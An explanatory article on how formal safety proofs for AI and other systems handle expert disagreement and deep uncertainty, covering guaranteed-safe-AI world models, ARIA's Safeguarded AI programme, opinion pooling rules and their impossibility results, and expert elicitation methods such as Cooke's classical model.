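# Expert Disagreement and Deep Uncertainty in Formal Models for Safety Proofs

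## What does a safety proof prove, and where does uncertainty enter it?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine, program or AI system will meet a stated requirement, such as a limit on the probability that it injures someone. Engineers have written such proofs, a practice called formal verification, for aircraft controllers, microprocessors and parts of operating systems. Every proof starts from premises, and the most important ones in a safety proof describe the world in which the system will act, such as how fast a car brakes on a wet road, how often a sensor fails, or what people do when an alarm sounds. Experts disagree about many of these premises, and some have too little evidence behind them to justify even a probability estimate. Researchers in statistics, nuclear engineering, climate science and AI safety have looked for ways to represent this disagreement and ignorance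 mathematically, so that the conclusion is no stronger than the premises allow.

Until recently, proving was the bottleneck, because verifying even modest software took specialists years. AI has changed that. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof checker can confirm every step of such an argument, but it can't confirm that a sensor fails as rarely as the premises state. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in premises like this one.

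### The three parts of a guarantee

Most discussion of such proofs for AI uses the vocabulary of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which divides a guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces evidence that other people can audit.

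Some useful properties need no world model. One can prove that a small change to a photograph never changes the label an image classifier gives it, because that property concerns only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Whether a person gets hurt depends on what happens after the system produces its output. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example of a specification about outcomes, in which the probability that the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. To check this specification, the verifier needs a model of what happens both when the AI acts and when it does nothing.

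In symbols, let S be the possible states of the world, A the system's possible actions and O its possible observations. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The three parts are then functions:

- World model: m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes.
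- Safety specification: ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]. For each policy and world model, it returns a number, such as the probability of harm.
- Verifier: V : Π × M → P([0, 1]). It computes or estimates that number, and may return a range where it cannot find the exact value.

The system has its guarantee when the verifier's answer falls inside a range that people have agreed to permit, for instance everything below 0.0001.

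The world model m appears in all three lines, so the result is a conditional guarantee: if the world behaves as m describes, the system meets the specification. Attackers have already exploited cases where this condition fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have been compromised by attacks on the physical hardware they run on. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If a proof's model of memory assumes that a bit changes only when a program writes to it, this attack can compromise the machine even though the proof is correct.

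Conclusions from testing depend on similar assumptions, though testers seldom write them down. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, we can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that road conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the conclusion would then no longer hold. They argue for explicit models partly by pointing to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

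### A ladder of world models

World models differ greatly in how much of the world's behaviour their makers have stated openly. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if successfully built. The ranking also shows where the uncertainty ends up.

| Level | World model | Where the uncertainty sits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | Out of sight, so nobody can bound it |
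| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Inside the simulator, with no clear sign of which predictions are unreliable |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from, say, the scientific literature | In the probabilities it spreads over explicit theories, and in theories it never generates |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | In the stated probabilities and in the auditors' judgement |
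| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | In the laws themselves, and in whether the system stays where those laws are accurate |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nowhere in the world model, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world |

Expert disagreement matters most on levels 2 and 3. A level 2 model may come from Bayesian induction, which starts with a probability for each candidate theory and updates it as data arrive. Machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Bayesian induction avoids this in principle, because rival theories keep some probability until the data rule them out. Exact Bayesian induction takes too much computation for most real problems, so builders must approximate it. On level 3, experts decide whether a model is good enough, and two competent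 auditors can disagree about the same equations.

A single system can mix levels. Its designers might meet level 5 for the sensors but come nowhere near that rigour for the people around the machine. This is normal in engineering, and it means the weakest part of the model usually limits the whole guarantee.

### Chance, ignorance and error

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions that call for different mathematics.

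Aleatory uncertainty comes from events that a model represents as random. A manufacturer who has run thousands of identical bearings may know their failure rate very well but not when a particular bearing will fail. What counts as random depends on the model, since an engineer who scanned that bearing for cracks could predict its failure better. In the definition above, Δ, the probability distribution over what happens next, represents aleatory uncertainty.

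Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose twenty pumps of a new design have all passed a test. The true failure rate could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and engineers would need more tests to tell which. As long as they can agree on how plausible each rate is, they can put a probability distribution over the rates and carry it through the proof. The guaranteed safe framework allows this because its world model can be a distribution over models instead of a single one.

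Deep uncertainty, which economists call Knightian after Frank Knight, is epistemic uncertainty for which experts cannot agree on, or justify, any single distribution. For example, drivers may become aggressive around autonomous cars. That behaviour lies in the future and depends partly on how the cars behave, and traffic engineers could defend quite different forecasts of it. Here the model can return a set of distributions, the outer P in the definition, without ranking them by likelihood. A closed, convex set of this kind is called a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in general. The modeller defines a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against every one.

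In an invented example, a specification allows a car at most 10 collisions per 100,000 trips. The model predicts 1 collision per 100,000 trips if other drivers are cautious and 15 if they are aggressive. An analyst who assigns each possibility a probability of one half gets an average of 8, so the car passes. A verifier that requires the car to meet the limit in both cases fails it. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over whether there were grounds for assigning the probabilities of one half.

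Misspecification means that no model under consideration is the true one. Safety engineers often install two sensors so that one can still work if the other fails. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. But if one use in 10,000 happens in fog thick enough to blind both, they fail together at least once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times the calculated rate. An analyst could put a distribution, or a set of distributions, over the individual failure rates and still miss this, because every model in the collection treats the failures as independent. The opposite assumption, that the collection contains the true model, is called realizability, and many theorems that make learning from data look safe depend on it.

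### What a small error per step does to a proof

One objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is the weakest, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof must cover every relevant effect of every action the system might take. The third is sound, but it gives no reason to think the explicit beliefs are true.

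The first reply comes with a calculation. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the model is right at all n steps, the proof applies and the system meets its specification. The real probability of meeting the specification is therefore at least the probability that the model is right throughout. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Carrying on to step n gives:

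P(the specification holds in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A controller that acts once a second reaches 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. So if a model has a 99.9% chance of being right at each step, a valid proof based on it supports only 37% confidence over that time. Keeping 99% confidence over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000. If ε stays at 0.001, the proof supports 99% confidence for only ten steps.

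The 0.37 is a lower bound. A model can be wrong in ways that cause no harm, so the real system may be much safer than the proof can show.

The floor also depends on how the errors are related. Multiplying the terms is valid if ε limits the chance of a first error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε limits only the overall chance of error at each step, the errors could be spread so that every possible run contains exactly one, and the floor drops to 1 − nε, which is zero here. If a model that is wrong at any step is wrong at every step, the floor is 0.999 however long the system runs. The two sensors in the fog are closer to this last case, because the independence assumption was false from the first day. For errors of that sort, the floor depends on the probability that the model is wrong at all, and 0.001 would be a very optimistic value for it.

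No proof supplies ε, so somebody has to judge it, and the experts who disagree about the model will probably disagree about ε as well. The formula also leaves out the chance that the whole argument is flawed, for instance because the specification is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways to keep n small. An operator can deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before letting it continue. A monitor can watch for signs that the model is inaccurate and hand control to a simpler backup, which matters for systems that can't be switched off safely, such as a moving car. Shorter periods help only if the check between them can catch a failing model. Without such a check, a hundred periods of ten steps still give the same 0.37.

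### Who is building such models

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's founding thesis of 2024, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work with people to model the setting in which an autonomous agent is deployed, and would let the agent act only within proven limits. The three planned strands of work were a modelling language and proof checker, the machine learning, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. Dalrymple wanted a single framework that could hold both Bayesian uncertainty, which one probability distribution can express, and Knightian uncertainty.

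Version 2.0, which ARIA issued in May 2026 after Nora Ammann took over as programme director, keeps that request but changes much of the plan around it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA made these changes because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected in the first thesis and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities this money was meant to buy would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, according to *Safeguarded AI*, and made cybersecurity the first target.

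The programme runs until the end of 2027. It has funded 22 theory projects, of which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven as closed. Their joint task is to write a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, with new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty. A £20 million call for security software is open on a rolling basis and, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, is meant to fund three to six teams with about £2.5–3.5 million each. ARIA requires the teams to supply machine-checked proofs under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack what they build.

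Security software is a comparatively easy place to start because its world model can often be limited to the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Modeling epidemics and the climate is a more distant goal. For scientific models of this kind, Ammann expects that researchers may need richer representations of uncertainty and may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct. Ammann also writes that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

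Those auditors need a way to write down what the experts do not know or do not agree on. Three representations recur across fields with this problem. A set of probability distributions can include each of the rival beliefs. Robust optimization looks for the decision that does best if the worst model in a set is true. With ensembles, researchers run many different models on the same question and compare the answers.

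## What is lost when disagreeing experts are averaged into one probability?

The simplest way to handle experts who disagree about a premise is to merge their probabilities into one before the proof begins, using a formula that statisticians call an opinion pool. AI risk analysts already do this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each parameter, discuss their estimates and estimate again. The analysts then aggregate the second round, even if the experts still disagree. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also merges expert opinion into a single distribution, which becomes an input to a larger probabilistic model.

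A verifier can use the merged number like any other. But there are many opinion pools (rules for merging probabilities), and different ones can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

### Two averages, two verdicts

Suppose a specification allows at most a 0.5% annual probability of harm. Three experts put the probability at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%.

The linear pool is a weighted average. If expert i gives event A the probability Pᵢ(A), and the weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1, then:

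P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

With equal weights the answer is 0.77%, and the system fails.

The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible outcome ω:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

The constant c makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. With equal weights the answer is 0.34%, and the system passes.

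The linear pool is higher because the third expert's 2% makes up 87% of the sum. The logarithmic pool in effect averages orders of magnitude, so the two low estimates have more influence. The result also depends on the weights. If the first two experts split equally the weight not given to the third, the system no longer passes under the linear pool once the third expert's weight exceeds about 19%, or under the logarithmic pool once it exceeds about 47%. Analysts can base the weights on how well each expert has done in tests, but they still have to choose the formula.

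Very low estimates pull the logarithmic pool down sharply. If the first expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool would drop from 0.34% to 0.07%, while the linear pool would drop only from 0.77% to 0.73%. A single expert who gives an outcome zero probability forces the logarithmic pool to zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts it as an advantage, because any member of a group can block an outcome. The effect is dangerous when the outcome is an accident, because one overconfident expert can remove the accident from the model.

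### Treating the experts' statements as data

The decision analyst P. A. Morris proposed a different approach in 1974, now known as supra-Bayesian pooling. A decision maker starts with a prior probability for each outcome, treats the experts' statements q₁, …, qₙ as data, much like instrument readings, and updates by Bayes' theorem:

P(ω | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(ω) × P(q₁, …, qₙ | ω)

The last term is the probability that the experts would say these things if ω were true. It has to account for how reliable each expert is and how much their evidence overlaps.

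In the easiest case, all the experts start from the same prior P₀, and each then sees private evidence that is independent of the others' evidence once the truth is fixed. As Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) show in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, the correct rule is then to multiply the experts' probabilities and divide out the repeated copies of the prior:

P(ω) ∝ P₀(ω)^(1−n) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω)

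Suppose the experts in the example shared a prior of 1%. Then the first expert's evidence must have cut the odds of harm about tenfold and the second's about fivefold, while the third's doubled them. Combining all three gives a 0.04% probability of harm. If the prior was 0.1%, the first expert's evidence left the odds unchanged, the second's doubled them and the third's raised them twentyfold, which gives a combined probability of 3.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, although the experts stated the same probabilities in both cases.

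Real experts also read the same papers and share the same blind spots. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) developed a model that allows for this dependence and found its results quite sensitive to it. Morris tried to avoid such modelling in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), where the decision maker multiplies a calibrated expert's probability by the prior and rescales. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) objected that this rule can't represent overlap between the decision maker's knowledge and the expert's, and that calibrating the expert properly requires the modelling Morris hoped to avoid. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call the supra-Bayesian approach very natural but doubt that a group could agree on the model it needs. Their doubt seems right for safety proofs, since people who can't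 agree on a failure rate would have to agree on a detailed model of one another's judgement.

Still, the approach makes clear that a pool is correct only if the experts came by their numbers in a certain way. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive such conditions for more than a dozen rules. Averaging, for instance, is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Dietrich and List argue for the logarithmic pool when experts have the same information, and for multiplication when their information is private. The example can therefore come out in at least four ways:

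| How the experts came by their numbers | Rule | Probability of harm | Verdict at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three is right, each with equal chance | Linear | 0.77% | Fails |
| All had the same evidence and interpreted it differently | Logarithmic | 0.34% | Passes |
| Each had independent evidence; shared prior of 1% | Multiplicative | 0.04% | Passes |
| Each had independent evidence; shared prior of 0.1% | Multiplicative | 3.9% | Fails |

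An analyst who picks a pool is making one of these assumptions, and it belongs among the premises of the proof.

### Why no pool has every desirable property

Often nobody knows how the experts' evidence overlaps, so statisticians have also tried to choose a pool by listing axioms, or properties any sensible pool should have. Three of these axioms matter most for proofs.

The first is respect for marginals, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. Grouping detailed outcomes into a broader category then gives the same answer before pooling as after it. The linear pool has this property and the logarithmic pool lacks it. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) shows this with two weather forecasters. Suppose two safety experts agree that the annual probability of harm is 1%, and that harm comes from either a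 fire or a flood but never both. One says 0.1% for fire and 0.9% for flood, and the other says the reverse. A logarithmic pool over fire, flood and no harm gives 0.3% to each hazard, or 0.6% in total, although both experts said 1%. An analyst could lower the pooled risk just by dividing accidents into finer categories.

External Bayesianity requires that, when all the experts receive the same new evidence, updating each of them and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Otherwise, as Dietrich and List point out, someone could steer the result by choosing when to release a piece of evidence. The logarithmic pool meets this requirement, but the linear pool generally does not. In the logarithmic pool, new evidence multiplies every expert's probability for ω by the same likelihood L(ω). Because the weights add up to 1, L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ equals L, so the pooled probability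 is multiplied by L(ω) too.

The last axiom is preservation of independence. If every expert regards two events as independent, they should be independent in the pooled distribution too.

No reasonable pool satisfies all three. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools both respect marginals and preserve unanimity, meaning that they reproduce any opinion all the experts share. Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight, which makes that expert a dictator. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pool can respect marginals, preserve unanimity, be externally Bayesian and avoid dictatorship. A linear pool also needs a dictator to preserve independence in general. The logarithmic pool does somewhat better. Koliander and colleagues show that it keeps separate components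 of a model independent when every expert treats them as independent, but it can't do this for every pair of events. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, similarly concluded that, with few exceptions, averaging the opinions of equally trusted experts cannot preserve independence universally.

Some scholars do not see these results as a problem. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statistician Dennis Lindley argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one person's. Genest and Zidek, whose *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is the classic review of the field, argued the same. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable, since an expert who expected the new evidence deserves more weight than one who did not. Dietrich and List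 question the independence axiom, because two events may look independent to every expert by accident rather than for a causal reason.

These replies are good if the pool only summarizes what a committee thinks, but a safety proof also calculates with the pooled probability. It splits harm into separate cases and adds their probabilities, updates on test results, and multiplies the probabilities of independent failures. Each step relies on one of the three axioms. Where the pool violates that axiom, the result depends on whether the analyst pooled before or after the step.

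### Two barriers that both experts call independent

Suppose harm occurs only if two barriers both fail. Two experts agree that the barriers fail independently, but one puts the probability of each failure at 0.001 and the other at 0.1. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.000001 for the first expert and 0.01 for the second. The equally weighted linear pool of these two probabilities is 0.0050.

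Another analyst might pool the single-barrier probabilities first, which gives 0.0505 for each barrier. Since everyone agrees that the barriers are independent, the analyst then multiplies the two and gets 0.0026. If the specification allows 0.003, the system fails on the first calculation and passes on the second, even though both analysts used the same experts, weights and pooling rule.

The figures differ because averaging the experts' joint distributions makes the barriers dependent. In the pooled distribution, the second barrier fails with probability 0.0505 if we know nothing about the first, but 0.099 if the first has failed. A failure is evidence that the pessimistic expert is right, and that expert expects the other barrier to fail more often too.

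External Bayesianity also fails here. If both experts learn that the first barrier has failed, neither changes their estimate for the second, so the average of their updated opinions is still 0.0505. The average reaches 0.099 only if the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to 99%. That change in weight follows a rule that Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Howard Raiffa, in which each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert gave to the evidence.

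If one of the experts is right about both barriers, and each is equally likely to be that expert, 0.0050 is the correct answer. The lower figure would be correct if being right about one barrier had no bearing on being right about the other, which is hard to believe when the barriers share a design. Ordinary engineering practice tends to produce the lower figure, because engineers assign a rate to each part and then combine the rates. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) formalizes a similar procedure, called premise-based pooling, in which a group first pools its opinions on basic events and lets these constrain the rest. Here that procedure would understate the risk by half, although it is a natural way to divide up a complicated question. With a third barrier of the same kind, the two figures become 0.00050 and 0.00013, almost a factor of four apart.

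The logarithmic pool removes the inconsistency. It gives 0.0104 for each barrier and 0.00011 for a double failure, whichever way the analyst proceeds. But a consistent pool isn't necessarily cautious, and this double-failure estimate is about 46 times lower than the linear pool's 0.0050 and nearly a hundred times lower than the pessimist's own.

### The case for pooling, and what it discards

A single probability distribution makes it much easier to decide whether to run the system. It obeys the laws of probability, so people can update it on new data and use it to compare designs and calculate expected costs. Pooled forecasts also tend to be accurate. The review *Combining forecasts* (1989) concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple combinations often do about as well as complex ones.

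Part of the case for averaging is mathematical. If we score forecasts by squared error, the error of the average forecast equals the experts' average error minus the variance of their forecasts. The average therefore never does worse than the expected error of a randomly chosen expert, and its advantage grows with disagreement. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) extends this idea by showing that each scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities has a matching pooling method that maximizes the guaranteed gain over trusting a random expert.

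These results concern the score a pool earns, usually over many questions, whereas a safety proof concerns one system and an event that may never have happened. A good forecasting record may also fail to show which pool to use. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two experts, the linear, logarithmic and simple multiplicative pools always fall on the same side of 50%. All three therefore get the same record if it counts only whether forecasts were on the right side of 50%, even though they may fall on opposite sides of a 0.5% limit.

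Pooling also discards the disagreement. Three experts who say 0.1%, 0.2% and 2% have the same linear pool as three who all say 0.77%. When the experts agree, the designers need to make the system safer, but when they disagree, someone should first ask the one who said 2% why the figure is so high, since that expert may know of a kind of failure that the others left out. Nuclear engineers faced this problem with an earthquake expert whose estimates were far from everyone else's.

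An expert's answer to one question can show how much to trust their answer to another. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers to the second question may be a good reason to ignore one professor on the first. A pool that respects marginals, with weights fixed in advance, can't take those answers into account, because it calculates the probability for each question only from the experts' probabilities for that question.

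If the verifier had checked each expert's figure separately against the 0.5% limit, the system would have passed on the first two and failed on the third. An engineer who receives only the pooled 0.77% can't tell that the verdict depends on whether the third expert is right.

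## How are experts' probabilities elicited and tested?

The three experts discussed earlier put the annual probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%. Their weighted average stays below a 0.5% limit only if the third expert gets a small enough weight. How the analysts obtained these numbers therefore matters, as does whether they had any evidence that the experts estimate probabilities well. Expert elicitation means collecting such judgements by a fixed procedure, so that others can check and criticize the result.

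### Asking for a range

The analyst first has to define a quantity that somebody could in principle measure. For example, the analyst can ask "Of 100,000 such sensors, how many will fail within a year?" instead of "How reliable is this sensor?", which has no definite answer. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing each question as a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible but impractical. The question should also use the units the experts normally think in, and one or two specialists should test it before the panel sees it.

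The analyst then asks the expert for a range instead of a single number, usually as the 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. If an expert's 95th percentile is 40 failures, the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is higher. The expert sees a 90% chance that the true number lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Experts can find it hard to give percentiles for small quantities. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of an expert who expects one of ten healthy coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. For similar reasons, experts who estimate very small percentages often put their 5th percentile at 0%. Safety proofs contain many very small probabilities, so it often helps to ask experts how many failures they would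 expect in a large number of trials.

To turn three percentiles into a full distribution, the analyst must decide how to spread the probability between them. A common choice is to spread it evenly within each interval, with 5% below the lowest percentile, 45% on each side of the median and 5% above the highest. The analyst sets the outer ends by extending the range of all the experts' answers by 10% on each side. Fitting a standard curve, such as a normal distribution, adds information the expert never gave. Either way, the analyst should show the expert what the fitted distribution implies, for instance a one in four chance of more than 25 failures, and let the expert revise it.

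The main bias to guard against is overconfidence, which makes experts' ranges too narrow. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 expert forecasts and found that the true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions. Anchoring makes overconfidence worse because people who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, so an expert who gives a best guess and then adds a margin often adds too little. Analysts can instead ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first, then the best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the true value lies within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts this four-step format to reduce overconfidence. Memorable events also distort estimates, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns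 that an expert may overestimate the chance that a recent, well-publicized failure will happen again.

### Cooke's classical model

Careful questions reduce overconfidence, but they don't reveal which experts are still overconfident. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a test for this, now known as the classical model. Alongside the target questions, experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, a panel meeting in November might estimate vaccination rates that an official report will publish in December. Experts are tested on whether their ranges contain the true answers about as often as their stated probabilities imply, not on whether they know the answers.

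The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After M seed questions, the analyst calculates the actual shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) and measures how far they are from p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s, p) is zero if the shares match exactly. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2M × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so a score near zero makes luck an unlikely explanation.

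An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of the whole scale that the four intervals take up. For one question the score is:

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The calculation does not use the true answer. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions.

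An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if calibration is below a cutoff. As *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains, the cutoff is there so that experts can maximize their long-run score only by stating what they believe. The analyst tries different cutoffs, forms the weighted linear pool for each, and scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

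In an invented example with ten seed questions, one true value falls below expert A's 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th percentile and the median, four fall between the median and the 95th percentile, and one falls above the 95th. This gives I(s, p) = 0.044, so the test statistic is 20 × 0.044, or about 0.89, and the p-value is 0.83. Suppose the analyst tries the cutoffs and, based on the results, keeps experts A and B and drops C.

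| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.452 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them instead of the expected one. B's calibration score is less than half of A's, but B's narrower ranges almost exactly make up for it.

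These weights could decide whether a system passes the 0.5% limit. If C is the expert who put the probability of harm at 2%, the pooled probability is 0.15% and the system passes. If A is that expert, the pooled probability is just over 1% and the system fails.

However, ten questions are too few for such fine distinctions. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical ranges, except that one got four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. They conclude that a difference of this size means little when both scores are well above 0.05, but the weighting formula still uses the full difference. The chi-square approximation is also poor with ten questions. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical study.

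### Letting the experts discuss

In the classical model, experts do not have to meet. Other methods rely on discussion, so an expert who knows of an unusual kind of failure can tell the others about it.

The oldest method is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. The IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Experts make private estimates, discuss one another's, and then make new private estimates without having to agree. The analyst averages the new estimates.

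The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, aims for agreement. Experts first give their own judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. Finally, they agree on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. They can do this without giving up their own opinions. The group doesn't have to choose a pooling formula, and it can give more weight to a good argument than to a good average record. But the experts' judgements may not be checked against known answers, and the final distribution doesn't show how far apart the experts were. The group may also follow its most confident member, who may not be the best calibrated.

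### How well do the experts and the weights do?

Most experts fail the calibration test in Cooke's classical model. Between 2006 and 2019, analysts used the model in 49 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety, in which 530 experts answered seed questions, 580 in all. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of the experts (26%) scored above 0.05 on calibration. In studies before 2006, 27% of 322 experts did. Within one panel, the best score is usually at least 10,000 times the worst. Cooke writes in Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status.

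Some of these differences could be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If all the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

Experts' scores differ, but weighting experts by score does not necessarily improve the pool. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study. This is weak evidence, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those questions. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions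 and tests them on the rest. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to set the weights on eight and test them on the other two. In this kind of test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the data.

These wins are measured by the product of calibration and information, and the gain comes from information. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score. Cooke and colleagues think the extra information is worth the lower calibration score, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The trade is less attractive for a safety proof, because a range that is too narrow may leave the real value outside what the proof covers, while one that is too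 wide may lead designers to add protection they don't need. Two test questions are also hardly enough to show that a range is too narrow.

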